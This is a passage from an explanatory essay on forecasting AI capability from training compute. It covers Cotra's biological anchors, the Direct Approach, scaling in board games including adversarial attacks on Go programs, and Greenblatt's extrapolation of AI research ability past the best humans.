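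| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low.

The lifetime anchor is 10,000 times the unadjusted total of 10²⁴. Cotra raised it partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their counterparts in nature, and partly because a low figure would have implied a high chance that a model on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's *StarCraft II* program, would already be transformative.

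For the neural network anchors, Cotra assumed that the model would do about as much computation per *subjective second* as a brain does per second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process what a person processes in one second, such as three or four words of text. She then gave the model as many parameters as a typical 2020 network that does that much computation, and used scaling laws to estimate how many training examples it would need. Finally, she multiplied by the *effective horizon length*, roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. This could be a second for predicting words and years for running a company. Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

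For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. A total of 10⁴¹ FLOP over a billion years works out to about 3,000 FLOP/s per animal. In a 2023 review of this anchor, Ahuja and Schmidt describe it as the computation done by all animals. It leaves out the animals' surroundings. Rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating food, predators and terrain, which might take more computation than the animals' brains.

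All six figures assume the methods of 2020, so Cotra projected that they would fall over time as algorithms improved. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She used a slower halving time of two to three years, because researchers can make progress more easily on a narrow test than on a transformative model. She also capped the total gain, so the evolution anchor, for example, could fall by at most about five orders of magnitude.

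This adjustment was much too small. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra assumed a gain of about 1.3-fold a year, while later estimates put it at threefold a year. Over six years, the compute needed would fall fivefold at her rate and 700-fold at the later one. Computing power also grew faster than she forecast, so effective compute rose about 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

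Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model gave a median date of 2043 for human-level AI, which the newer growth rates moved to 2030. The choice of anchors mattered less. Astral Codex Ten reports that using only the anchor for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely have changed Cotra's forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. The forecast therefore depends less on the evolution and genome anchors, but this doesn't show that the middle anchor is right.

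### Text that a judge can't tell from a person's

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, object that biological anchors predict only the final goal, with no earlier milestones to check. They also note that Cotra's combined estimate spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Their alternative, the *Direct Approach*, uses a version of the Turing test. If an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from those of real scientists, the model must be at least as competent as the scientists at the task. A model can also be competent without being indistinguishable from a person, just as a program can play excellent Go in a style that nobody would mistake for a person's.

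The method relies on the loss above the floor. If the floor is the true unpredictability of human text, this remaining loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the real pattern of human writing. Call it d. An ideal judge reads the text one token at a time and updates the odds that a machine wrote it, gaining d units of evidence per token on average. Starting from even odds, reaching 90% confidence takes about:

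tokens needed = 1.76 / d

When d is 0.02, the judge needs 88 tokens. Human judges miss most of the available clues, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply this number by a *slowdown factor*. If that factor is 50, a person needs 4,400 tokens, which is most of the length of an average scientific paper. Liu notes in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that halving the loss above the floor doubles the time the judge needs.

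The final step uses DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law to find how much compute reduces d to the required level. In that law, d is roughly proportional to C^(−0.154), where C is training compute. Doubling the length of text that passes for human therefore takes about 90 times the compute. For an average paper of 5,600 tokens and a slowdown factor of 53, the required compute is around 10³¹ FLOP with 2022 methods.

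Because progress is this slow, the answer is extremely sensitive to the required length and the slowdown factor, which nobody has measured. In a later version, Epoch AI took both from an internal poll. The 80% range for the required length was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which moves the answer by 13 orders of magnitude. The middle 70% of estimates for the slowdown factor ran from about 10 to 290, which moves it by nearly ten more. Barnett and Besiroglu propose reducing this uncertainty by showing volunteers text one word at a time, paying them for quick and accurate judgments, and comparing their performance with the ideal judge's.

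Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, describes the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound. It is an upper bound because a model could do a scientist's work without writing exactly like one. In a comment on the site Dwarkesh, a reader corrects an essay that missed this and treated 10³⁵ FLOP as the amount needed for an AI that could write a scientific paper. Epoch AI later moved its estimates closer to 10²⁵ FLOP to allow for methods that need less compute, so an estimate of 10³² became 10³⁰.

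The bound also depends on the scaling law holding for many more orders of magnitude, and that law was fitted to general internet text, not scientific papers. The fitted floor might reflect a limit of one kind of model instead of the true unpredictability of the text. In that case, even a model at the floor would differ from human writers in ways a judge could detect, and the bound could be too low.

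### Different machines, different uses of compute

Eliezer Yudkowsky's main objection to biological anchors is that brains and computers use computation too differently for the amount a brain uses to predict the amount human-level AI will need. He points out that a brain runs on 20 watts, yet nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People reject that comparison because they know how differently cells and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thinks they would also reject the comparison based on computation if they knew how brains and future AI systems used it.

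Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain has to do a huge number of things at once, whereas a chip can take billions of steps a second, one after another. A fast machine that works in sequence can imitate a slow one that works in parallel, but the reverse is often impossible, so a well-designed AI might need much less computation than a brain. Yudkowsky thinks the amount depends mainly on how much researchers know about building minds, and that we can't predict from biology how quickly they will learn.

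Defenders of the anchors reply that computation is a better guide than energy because AI systems have kept improving as developers used more computation. They also treat the anchors as loose upper bounds. If engineers can use computation at least as well as evolution did, they should need no more than evolution used, and a more efficient method would only make human-level AI arrive sooner.

Yudkowsky answers that such a bound assumes the chosen method would work at that size. In 2021 he expected the GPT design to level off not far beyond GPT-3. Models have since improved far beyond that point, and Astral Codex Ten finds that no paradigm shift of the kind he had in mind had occurred by 2026. This isn't a clean test of the 2021 design, because developers have changed their data and training methods a great deal, but it does suggest that effective compute remained a usable measure for longer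 than he expected.

His objection is strongest against using an anchor as a central estimate. It is weaker against using one as a generous upper bound, though a bound of 10⁴¹ FLOP has little practical use. The objection about finding the algorithm is harder to answer by raising the compute estimate, because researchers test many ideas before a successful training run, and neither a brain's lifetime computation nor the final run's compute includes that search.

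### Checking the anchors against real models

Existing models provide a partial test of the lifetime total. This table converts training compute into human lifetimes of computation at three brain speeds. It covers three OpenAI models, using figures from Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, and the upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Lifetimes at 10¹³ FLOP/s | Lifetimes at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Lifetimes at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
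|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 × 10²¹ | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.00004 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 30 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |

Training GPT-4 used 20 lifetimes of human brain computation at Carlsmith's central figure. GPT-4 knew more facts than any person, but its time horizon was only about 4 minutes. If the central figure is right, a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough for 2023 methods to match an adult. If the true figure is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, GPT-4 had only a fifth of a lifetime, and the comparison is much weaker evidence that those methods needed more than a lifetime's worth.

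A model's capability depends on training methods as much as on total compute. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1 and was far stronger than GPT-4 at math and science, but it used less than a fifth of GPT-4's training compute. Measuring training compute in human lifetimes would therefore wrongly rank GPT-4 above R1.

Effective compute could correct for this only with an efficiency multiplier for how the brain learns. Cotra's move from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ FLOP amounts to a guess that this multiplier is about 10,000 relative to 2020 methods. Nobody can measure the multiplier in the usual way, which would mean training a 2020 network until it matches an adult and comparing the compute.

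How far models have moved along Cotra's scale depends on how fast methods have improved since 2020, which is uncertain. If methods improved threefold a year for six years, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods, slightly above the lifetime anchor. If they improved tenfold a year, the best guess in Ho's essay for Epoch AI, the same run is equivalent to 10³² FLOP, which is the median for the short-horizon anchor, the next one up.

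The lack of a second Industrial Revolution doesn't by itself refute the anchors that models have passed, because Cotra's figures are medians of wide ranges and people take time to put new technology to use. Cotra's horizon describes how much experience is needed to judge a change during training, whereas METR's time horizon measures what a trained model can do. Astral Codex Ten uses the second to rule out Cotra's short-horizon anchor, on the grounds that models already complete tasks that take people hours. Predicting the next token gives feedback almost at once, and models trained mostly that way have learned to do much longer tasks. This is some evidence that long training horizons are less necessary than the higher anchors assume, although reinforcement learning on whole tasks has also helped.

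The Direct Approach is also hard to check against these models. For a training run of GPT-4's size with 2022 methods and a slowdown factor of 53, the formula predicts that an expert could identify the text as machine-written after about 700 tokens. But an expert might recognize a chatbot much sooner by its style, because companies train chatbots to sound like assistants. Recognizing it that way would reveal little about whether the chatbot could do the expert's job.

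### Why a human mark gives no slope

Carlsmith's figure is a plausible loose bound on the computing speed needed to run a system with human abilities, given the right software. Effective compute measures training, so the figure doesn't fix a point on that scale. The lifetime total of 10²⁴ FLOP is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the computation needed to reach human level, because weaker algorithms may need much more and better ones could need less.

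An exact compute figure for human level would not show how capability grows beyond it, because estimating a slope takes at least two points and the average brain provides one. Suppose 10¹⁵ FLOP/s were just enough to run a human-level system. A company with 10¹⁶ FLOP/s could run ten such systems, one system at ten times human speed, or a single model that does ten times as much computation per second of experience. The first two options would get more work done at the same level of ability. Only the third might produce a smarter system, and we couldn't tell how much smarter from the brain figure alone.

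The Direct Approach has a similar limit. It measures how closely a model imitates human writing, so a perfect score means only that a judge can't tell the model's writing from a human's. If a model wrote better papers than any scientist, a judge might easily identify them for that reason, and the test wouldn't measure how much better they were.

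## Games in which programs already surpass humans

Board games provide measurements both below and above human level, which brain-compute estimates lack. Programs have gone from random moves to play that no person can match, and researchers can measure their strength at each stage by having them play each other. The results show whether the curve of strength against compute bent at human level, whether the curve below that level could have predicted the curve above it, and where extra compute stopped helping.

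### Elo ratings

Chess and Go players compare themselves with *Elo ratings*. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. The gap between two players' ratings gives the stronger player's expected score per game:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A player 200 points ahead should score 76%, one 400 points ahead 91%, and one 800 points ahead 99%. These expected scores depend only on the gap between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change them. The formula has the same S-shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an opponent in place of a benchmark.

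Elo ratings assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C even more reliably. This fails in rock-paper-scissors. If one player always chose rock, another always chose paper, and a third always chose scissors, their ratings would be equal and wouldn't predict who beats whom.

### Hex on boards of different sizes

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used DeepMind's AlphaZero method to train about 200 neural networks to play Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing tokens, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In AlphaZero, a network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses its suggestions to look ahead and choose a better move. The program plays itself, and training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and predict the winners. The search then starts from better suggestions, and the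 cycle repeats.

The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9. An existing program, MoHex, can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones set perfect play at zero Elo and measured how far below it each network was.

The curve of playing strength against training compute had the same shape on every board. With very little compute, the programs played no better than at random. Strength then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute and levelled off at perfect play. At that slope, a program with twice its opponent's training compute should score about 70%. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

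A formula fitted only to the smaller boards predicted the curves on the larger ones, and its error shrank quickly as Jones added more board sizes. According to the full formula, perfect play on a 9×9 board takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the factor of seven held for larger boards, a 13×13 board would take about 2,400 times as much compute, but MoHex could not be used to confirm that the resulting program played perfectly.

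The Hex experiment shows that a straight line can predict playing strength well right up to a ceiling and then fail completely. Someone who saw only the rising part of one curve could not have predicted where it would stop. The experiment did not include human players, so it doesn't show what happens at human level.

Jones also varied how much the programs searched during play. With each tenfold increase in training compute, a program could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the search compute, until almost no search remained. In language models, more training compute can also replace compute used at inference, though the rate varies more between tasks.

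### The slope differs between games

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran similar experiments on Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players rotate a quarter of the board at the end of each turn. Strength again rose linearly with the log of training compute until play was nearly perfect. In both games, each tenfold increase in compute added about 220 Elo points, less than half the gain in Hex. A program trained with twice as much compute as its opponent would therefore have an expected score of only 59%.

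The reason for the difference is unclear. The games differ, and Jones made networks both deeper and wider while Neumann and Gros only made them wider. A forecaster who applied the slope from Hex to Connect Four would have greatly overestimated the gains.

The networks' loss on positions with known solutions poorly predicted how playing strength would scale. A network can make many small errors that don't affect the result, or a few that lose the game.

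Two other games, Checkers and Oware, a game of capturing seeds, did not follow the pattern. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that strength in both games rose steadily with network size and then abruptly began to fall. Oware programs with different training settings reached higher ratings, so the decline was not caused by programs reaching perfect play.

The likely cause is that some positions come up more often than others in training. Both games end with few pieces on the board, so the same simple endings recur often. The larger Oware networks became better at judging these endings but worse at judging openings, which matter much more. The largest network improved on early positions, then got worse at them late in training. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would have predicted further gains.

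### Go programs past the best professionals

The clearest record of a program passing human level is in Go. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started with random play and learned entirely from games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give these ratings:

| Program | Result against people | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
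| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | – | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat European champion Fan Hui in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | – | 5,185 |

The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human. By the Elo formula, that person would win about one game in 5,600. Nobody has played enough games to check this, and the estimate depends on a chain of matches, most of them between programs. The formula was accurate for the smaller gap of 327 points between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, where it predicts a score of 87% and AlphaGo Zero won 89–11.

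In an earlier three-day run with a smaller network, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. Silver and colleagues describe learning as smooth throughout, with no sign of a change in pace at human level. There was little reason to expect one, since nothing in the training depended on how well people play.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program defeated it within a day of training. They warn that training on expert data may limit a system to the experts' level. Language models learn first from human text, so a smooth curve in Go is only weak evidence that the curve for language models will be smooth. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is a closer parallel to the self-taught Go program.

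AlphaGo Zero's improvement over AlphaGo Lee would have been hard to predict from compute alone. AlphaGo Zero played on 4 of Google's TPU chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. In a separate test, a newer network design added over 600 Elo points, and combining two networks into one added about 600 more. Converting those 1,200 points into a compute-equivalent gain requires knowing how quickly Elo rises with compute in Go. The gain would be 250-fold at the rate measured for Hex and about 280,000-fold at the rate for Connect Four.

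### A long record in chess

Chess programs surpassed humans long enough ago that their progress before and after that point can be compared. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs on ordinary PCs passed the best humans around 2005.

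On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, the leading program had a rating of 1,631 in 1984. By July 2020 the top rating was 3,558, according to Grace, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. If the best humans are rated about 2,850, programs gained roughly 58 points a year before reaching that level around 2005 and 47 a year afterwards. The rate of progress therefore hardly changed at human level. But developers had faster computers and better software each year, so this trend doesn't show how much compute alone contributed.

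*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* isolates the effect of compute by testing a single program, Stockfish 8, with less and less of it. The analyst had the program play against a copy with half the thinking time, recorded the difference in Elo, and repeated this 12 times. This table groups the results into three 16-fold increases in compute:

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating | Average gain per doubling |
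|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,300 | 1,903 to 2,802 | 225 |
| 68,300 to 1.1 million | 2,802 to 3,205 | 101 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3,205 to 3,302 | 24 |

Gains per doubling shrank across the whole range, with no obvious kink at human level, which falls near the start of the middle row. Ratings above human level would still have been hard to predict. Extending a straight line through the first row over the next eight doublings gives a rating of about 4,600, which is 1,300 points too high. A forecaster who allowed for shrinking gains would have done better, but the individual measurements are noisy. The two doublings just below human level added 86 and 277 points, and the one that crossed it added 175.

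The measured curve also depends on the program. Another engine, Houdini 3, kept gaining at least 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million positions per move, but Stockfish 8 fell below that rate at around 1 million. Developers may have tuned the two programs for different amounts of compute.

Earlier researchers had seen returns to compute shrink well before programs reached human level. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson took versions of his chess program Belle that searched to different depths and played them against each other. Grace reports that each extra level of search, which takes about six times the compute, added around 200 rating points between 1,400 and 2,000 but less above that. Later programs passed 3,500, so the shrinking returns reflected a limit of Belle rather than of chess.

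### Better software or faster computers

Chess also allows direct measurement of an efficiency multiplier, because old programs still run on new computers. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as Stockfish 13. This implies that efficiency grew about 1.5-fold a year, slower than most estimates for language models. The test covered only fast games, so the multiplier could differ in slower ones.

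Over the same eight years, good home processors became about eight times as fast. Giving Stockfish 3 that much more compute raised its rating by 189 points. This is half the 379-point gap between the two versions on an independent rating list, but only 30% of the 631-point gap in the Stockfish team's own tests. A program's rating tends to rise more in matches against its own earlier versions than against a variety of opponents.

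Other estimates give different shares. Grace attributes about half of the long-run progress to hardware, with a lot of uncertainty. *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* reports an estimate that about two-thirds of the progress in another engine, Crafty, came from hardware and one-third from software.

Gains from software and gains from hardware may not be cleanly separable. John Kominek, in the forum thread *The future of computer chess*, points out that Stockfish's developers use what is effectively a supercomputer cluster to improve a program that people run on laptops and phones. A test on an old laptop would show the improvement as a software gain, even though faster hardware made it possible. The same problem arises when an AI company uses a large model to produce training data for a small one.

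A reference program can also be too weak to be useful. The analyst who compared the Stockfish versions first tried Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games. The result showed that Stockfish was far stronger but not by how much. Measuring such a large gap requires intermediate opponents, and any errors in those comparisons add up.

### Draws and perfect play

Part of the flattening in chess comes from the way Elo treats draws. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program trained on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program, a version of Stockfish, after four hours of training. In a later 100-game match it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, a score of 64%, or a lead of about 100 Elo points. Against the champion shogi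 program it won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8, a lead of about 400 points. Its lead in chess was a quarter as large, even though it lost no games, because Elo counts each draw as half a win.

A program that wins 10% of its games, loses 2% and draws the rest scores 54%, which corresponds to a lead of 28 Elo points. If draws are excluded, its five wins for every loss correspond to a lead of 280 points. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, a discussion of engine tests, one contributor reports that gains from extra compute shrink much less as engines get stronger if draws are left out. How sharply returns to compute diminish therefore depends partly on how one counts draws.

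Perfect play would still be a limit even if draws were left out. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. If so, even a perfect player can't beat an opponent that makes no losing mistakes. A program that drew half its games against a perfect player and lost the rest would score 25%, so by the Elo formula the perfect player would be only about 190 points ahead.

Nobody knows exactly how high a chess rating can go. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* discusses a rough estimate of 4,000 for an essentially unbeatable machine. In the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, a contributor extrapolated from the engine Komodo's gains that doubling its thinking time would stop helping at about 3,700 to 3,800. These ceilings depend on the rating scale. *The latest CCRL update (6th December 2025)* (2025) lists three engines between 4,077 and 4,090, but those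 ratings are for a version of chess with shuffled starting positions and come from a separate pool of opponents.

*Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, a forum post by Jouni, reports that Stockfish drew 98% of its games against itself at one time limit and 100% when the time was doubled. This is some evidence that Stockfish is close to perfect, but it is weak, because two copies of a program may have the same weaknesses and fail to exploit each other's mistakes.

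### Strong ratings with weak spots

Go programs turned out to have serious weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs specifically to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by causing KataGo to make serious blunders, although they were not good at Go in general. Other leading programs had the same weakness, and human experts learned to exploit it without a computer's help.

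If those games were the only data, the Elo formula would rate the adversaries about 600 points above KataGo. That rating would be misleading, because the adversaries win by exploiting a particular weakness, which some other strong programs share, rather than by playing Go better. As in the rock-paper-scissors example, a single number can't rank all the players.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three ways to defend Go programs: training on positions designed by hand to expose the weakness, training repeatedly against new adversaries, and using a different network design. Some of the defenses stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries could beat every defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks exploited variations of the same weakness.

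A rating averages over the opponents a program has faced, so a program can be far above human level on average and still fail in rare situations. KataGo had such a weakness, but its developers had little reason to notice it because ordinary strong opponents did not exploit it. AlphaGo Zero came to understand ladders, a capturing pattern that human beginners learn early, only late in training. This suggests that programs build up skill differently from people.

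The same caution applies to effective compute, which also summarizes performance on chosen tests. Someone looking for a weakness may still find one in a system with a high figure.

### How far the analogy goes

Programs can improve at games unusually easily by using more compute. The rules of a game are fixed, and AlphaGo Zero had an exact copy of them, so it could work out the consequences of any sequence of moves without error. A scientist planning an experiment or a manager planning a product launch has no such simulator. Real-world results can also take months and are often hard to trace to a particular decision.

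Self-play provides an almost unlimited supply of training data at the right level of difficulty. AlphaGo Zero's longest run generated 29 million games, and because it played against itself, its opponent improved as fast as it did. Programming and mathematics come closest, since a computer can check many of the answers, but someone still has to supply problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. Tasks such as writing a useful history book have no equivalent of a game's final score.

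Progress in games may also look faster than progress elsewhere because it is easy to measure. Grace warns that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when developers use the measurements to guide their work. An Elo rating measures exactly what a game-playing program is trained to do, while a benchmark score covers only part of what people want from a general-purpose AI system.

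Games could, however, understate the returns to compute because they can limit how much a player can improve. In Connect Four, for example, every position has a best possible move. Science and engineering have no known equivalent of perfect play, so the plateaus in Hex and chess give little reason to expect a plateau at a similar distance above human level in those fields. The slopes are no easier to apply to those fields, since they differed more than twofold between Hex and Connect Four even though both programs learned by the same basic method.

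## Extrapolating beyond the best humans

The slopes from board games don't carry over to science or engineering, so some researchers have estimated a slope for professional work. They measure how fast AI systems improved across the range of human ability and assume that the improvement continues beyond it.

Ryan Greenblatt makes the most explicit attempt at this extrapolation in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. He starts from the point at which AI systems do nearly all of a company's AI research, so that removing all but five or ten people would slow progress by less than 5%. His median guess is that better software would then raise effective compute by about six orders of magnitude (OOMs) within a year. He considers how much more capable those six OOMs would make AI systems, and calls the essay more speculative than his usual work.

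### Copies, speed and quality

A developer with better software can run more copies of a model, run each copy faster, or build a smarter model. Greenblatt guesses that each OOM could simultaneously give three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals, such as moving from the 2,000th best software engineer to the 100th best. He expects the improvement in rank per OOM to stay about the same once a system is in the top quarter of a profession. If a system already matched the best human, another 20-fold improvement would make it as good as the best person among the populations of 20 Earths.

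Greenblatt prefers a version that measures quality in standard deviations (SDs), the usual unit for the spread of a bell curve. Someone 1 SD above the median is better than 84% of the profession, and someone 2 SDs above is better than 98%. In a profession of two million people, 4 SDs above is about 63rd place, and 5 SDs above is slightly better than anyone. He estimates that each OOM adds about 1.2 SDs, along with the same extra copies and speed, but he calls the error bars huge.

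This is his picture of the first year:

| | At full automation | Six OOMs later |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed relative to a human | 50× | 200× |
| Equivalent number of human researchers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Quality in AI research, by the rank rule | 10th best human | Best on about 10 million Earths |
| Quality in AI research, by the SD rule | 0.5 SDs below the best human | 6 to 7 SDs above the best human |

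The starting speed of 50× combines several guesses: 3× for working around the clock, 5× for thinking faster, 2× for better coordination, and 2× for switching to cheaper models on easy work. Greenblatt chose the split between copies, speed and quality to give an intuition, and he doesn't claim it is the best split.

### Exams, contests, brains and Go

The first evidence for the SD rule comes from exams that people also take. Greenblatt converted the percentile scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into SDs. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on the two main parts of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on AP calculus, for an average of 1.2. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, which gives 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM.

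GPT-4 also cost about 20 times as much per token when it came out. Better software doesn't have to raise running costs that much, but the exam results are no reason to expect three times as many copies on top of the gain in quality.

Contest results suggest a similar figure. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each did about 1 SD better than the previous model on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and on AIME, a math competition. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt assumes a similar increase before that. But he counts only reinforcement learning compute, which was part of the total. If it began at 20% of pretraining compute, the share estimated for DeepSeek-R1, multiplying it by ten would raise total training compute only 2.5-fold, and a 1 SD gain would equal about 2.5 SDs per OOM of total compute.

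The comparison with brains gives a much steeper slope. People whose brains are 1 SD larger, or about 12% by volume, score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in size is about 20 successive increases of 12%, which would add 6 SDs. If ten times the training compute only makes a model about three times as large, the gain falls to 3 SDs. Greenblatt gives this evidence little weight because age and genes may affect both brain size and IQ, and because no human brain is close to ten times the normal size.

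For Go, he used the training curve of one version of AlphaGo Zero. Between hours 15 and 40 of training, the program went from roughly the level of the 1,000th best human to slightly above the best. It gained about 1.9 SDs for a little under three times the compute, or about 4 SDs per OOM. Comparing two moments in one training run can overstate the gain per OOM, and a larger version seems to have needed more compute to cross the same range. He settles on 2 to 4 SDs per OOM, and perhaps only 1 if the program can't search ahead while playing.

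The estimates therefore range from under 1 to 6 SD per OOM. Greenblatt relies most on the language models, which are closest to the systems he wants to predict, though none of them had surpassed the best humans across a profession.

He also suggests a method that doesn't require counting compute. Suppose AI systems take two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of the best few researchers, a distance of about 3 SDs. If automated research then produces five years of normal progress in one year, the systems should cover that distance another 2.5 times, for a gain of 7.5 SDs. But AI may already be speeding up research while the systems cross that range. If they cross it in one year, with progress at three times the normal rate, that is three years of normal progress, and the predicted gain falls to about 5 SDs. Forecasters can use this method only after they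 have seen AI systems cross that range.

### Curves that agree up to human level

Each additional SD improves rank by a larger factor than the one before. Going from the median to 1 SD above it reduces the number of people ahead about threefold. Going from 4 to 5 SDs reduces it 110-fold, and going from 10 to 11 would reduce it 40,000-fold. The two rules must therefore diverge as effective compute grows.

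The system in the table below starts as the tenth best in a profession of two million, 4.4 SDs above the median. After six steps of the rank rule, it reaches 7.4 SDs, a level that one person in 13 trillion would exceed. After six steps of 1.2 SDs, it reaches 11.6 SDs, which one person in 6 × 10³⁰ would exceed on a bell curve. The table also includes a slope of 0.9 SDs per OOM and a curve that flattens, with each OOM closing 28% of the remaining distance to a ceiling of 6 SDs.

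| OOMs from the tenth best human | 20-fold better rank per OOM | 1.2 SDs per OOM | 0.9 SDs per OOM | Ceiling at 6 SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| −2 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| −1 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| +1 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| +3 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| +6 | 7.4 | 11.6 | 9.8 | 5.8 |

Below the starting point, the rank rule and the curve with a ceiling never differ by more than 0.1 SDs, and the line with a slope of 0.9 stays within about 0.3 SDs of both. The line with a slope of 1.2 is up to 1 SD away from them. But estimates of a single step between two models range from 0.5 to 1.9 SDs across the exams, so the data are too noisy to rule out any of the four.

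Six OOMs later, the curves range from 5.8 to 11.6 SDs. On the lowest curve, the system is slightly better than the best person in 100 such professions. Comparisons with people are meaningless on the highest, because no number of births would produce someone that capable. Greenblatt puts the limit of human variation at about 7 to 9 SDs. Above that, an SD is a unit on an imagined bell curve, and nobody can measure its size with a test.

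Greenblatt thinks the rank rule may fit better around the level of top humans, where AI progress has often been slower than 1.2 SDs per OOM, and the SD rule may fit better above that level. He argues for the SD rule using Go. He supposes that a program trained today with 10²⁵ FLOP would have three to eight OOMs more effective compute than the first program to beat the best human, and he expects it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Under the rank rule, reaching that level takes about seven OOMs, so the example counts against the rule if the true gap is three OOMs but not if it is eight. Go may also have steeper returns than research.

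Each further gain in ability may also bring less practical benefit. Greenblatt notes that the best researchers at AI companies seem to get far more out of the same computers than the median researcher, so the benefit doesn't appear to shrink near the top of the human range. He still considers it plausible that the benefit shrinks sharply just above that range.

### Effective compute in the AI Futures model

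Forecasts of very rapid AI progress need a slope like this one. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025), by the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, uses effective compute as its main measure of capability and ties the later stages to it.

The model first estimates how much effective compute is enough for an *Automated Coder*, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. METR's trend gives a time horizon for each past date, and estimates of compute and software progress give the effective compute for the same date. Together they give a curve of time horizon against effective compute, which the forecasters extend until it reaches the horizon they think an Automated Coder would need.

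After that, the important quantity is *research taste*, or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the model, an AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations for each order of magnitude of effective compute. Better taste makes each experiment more useful, which improves the software and raises effective compute again.

| Link in the model | Basis |
|---|---|
| Effective compute to time horizon | METR's trend on software tasks, extended on the assumption that doublings get easier |
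| Time horizon to full automation of coding | A guess about the horizon required |
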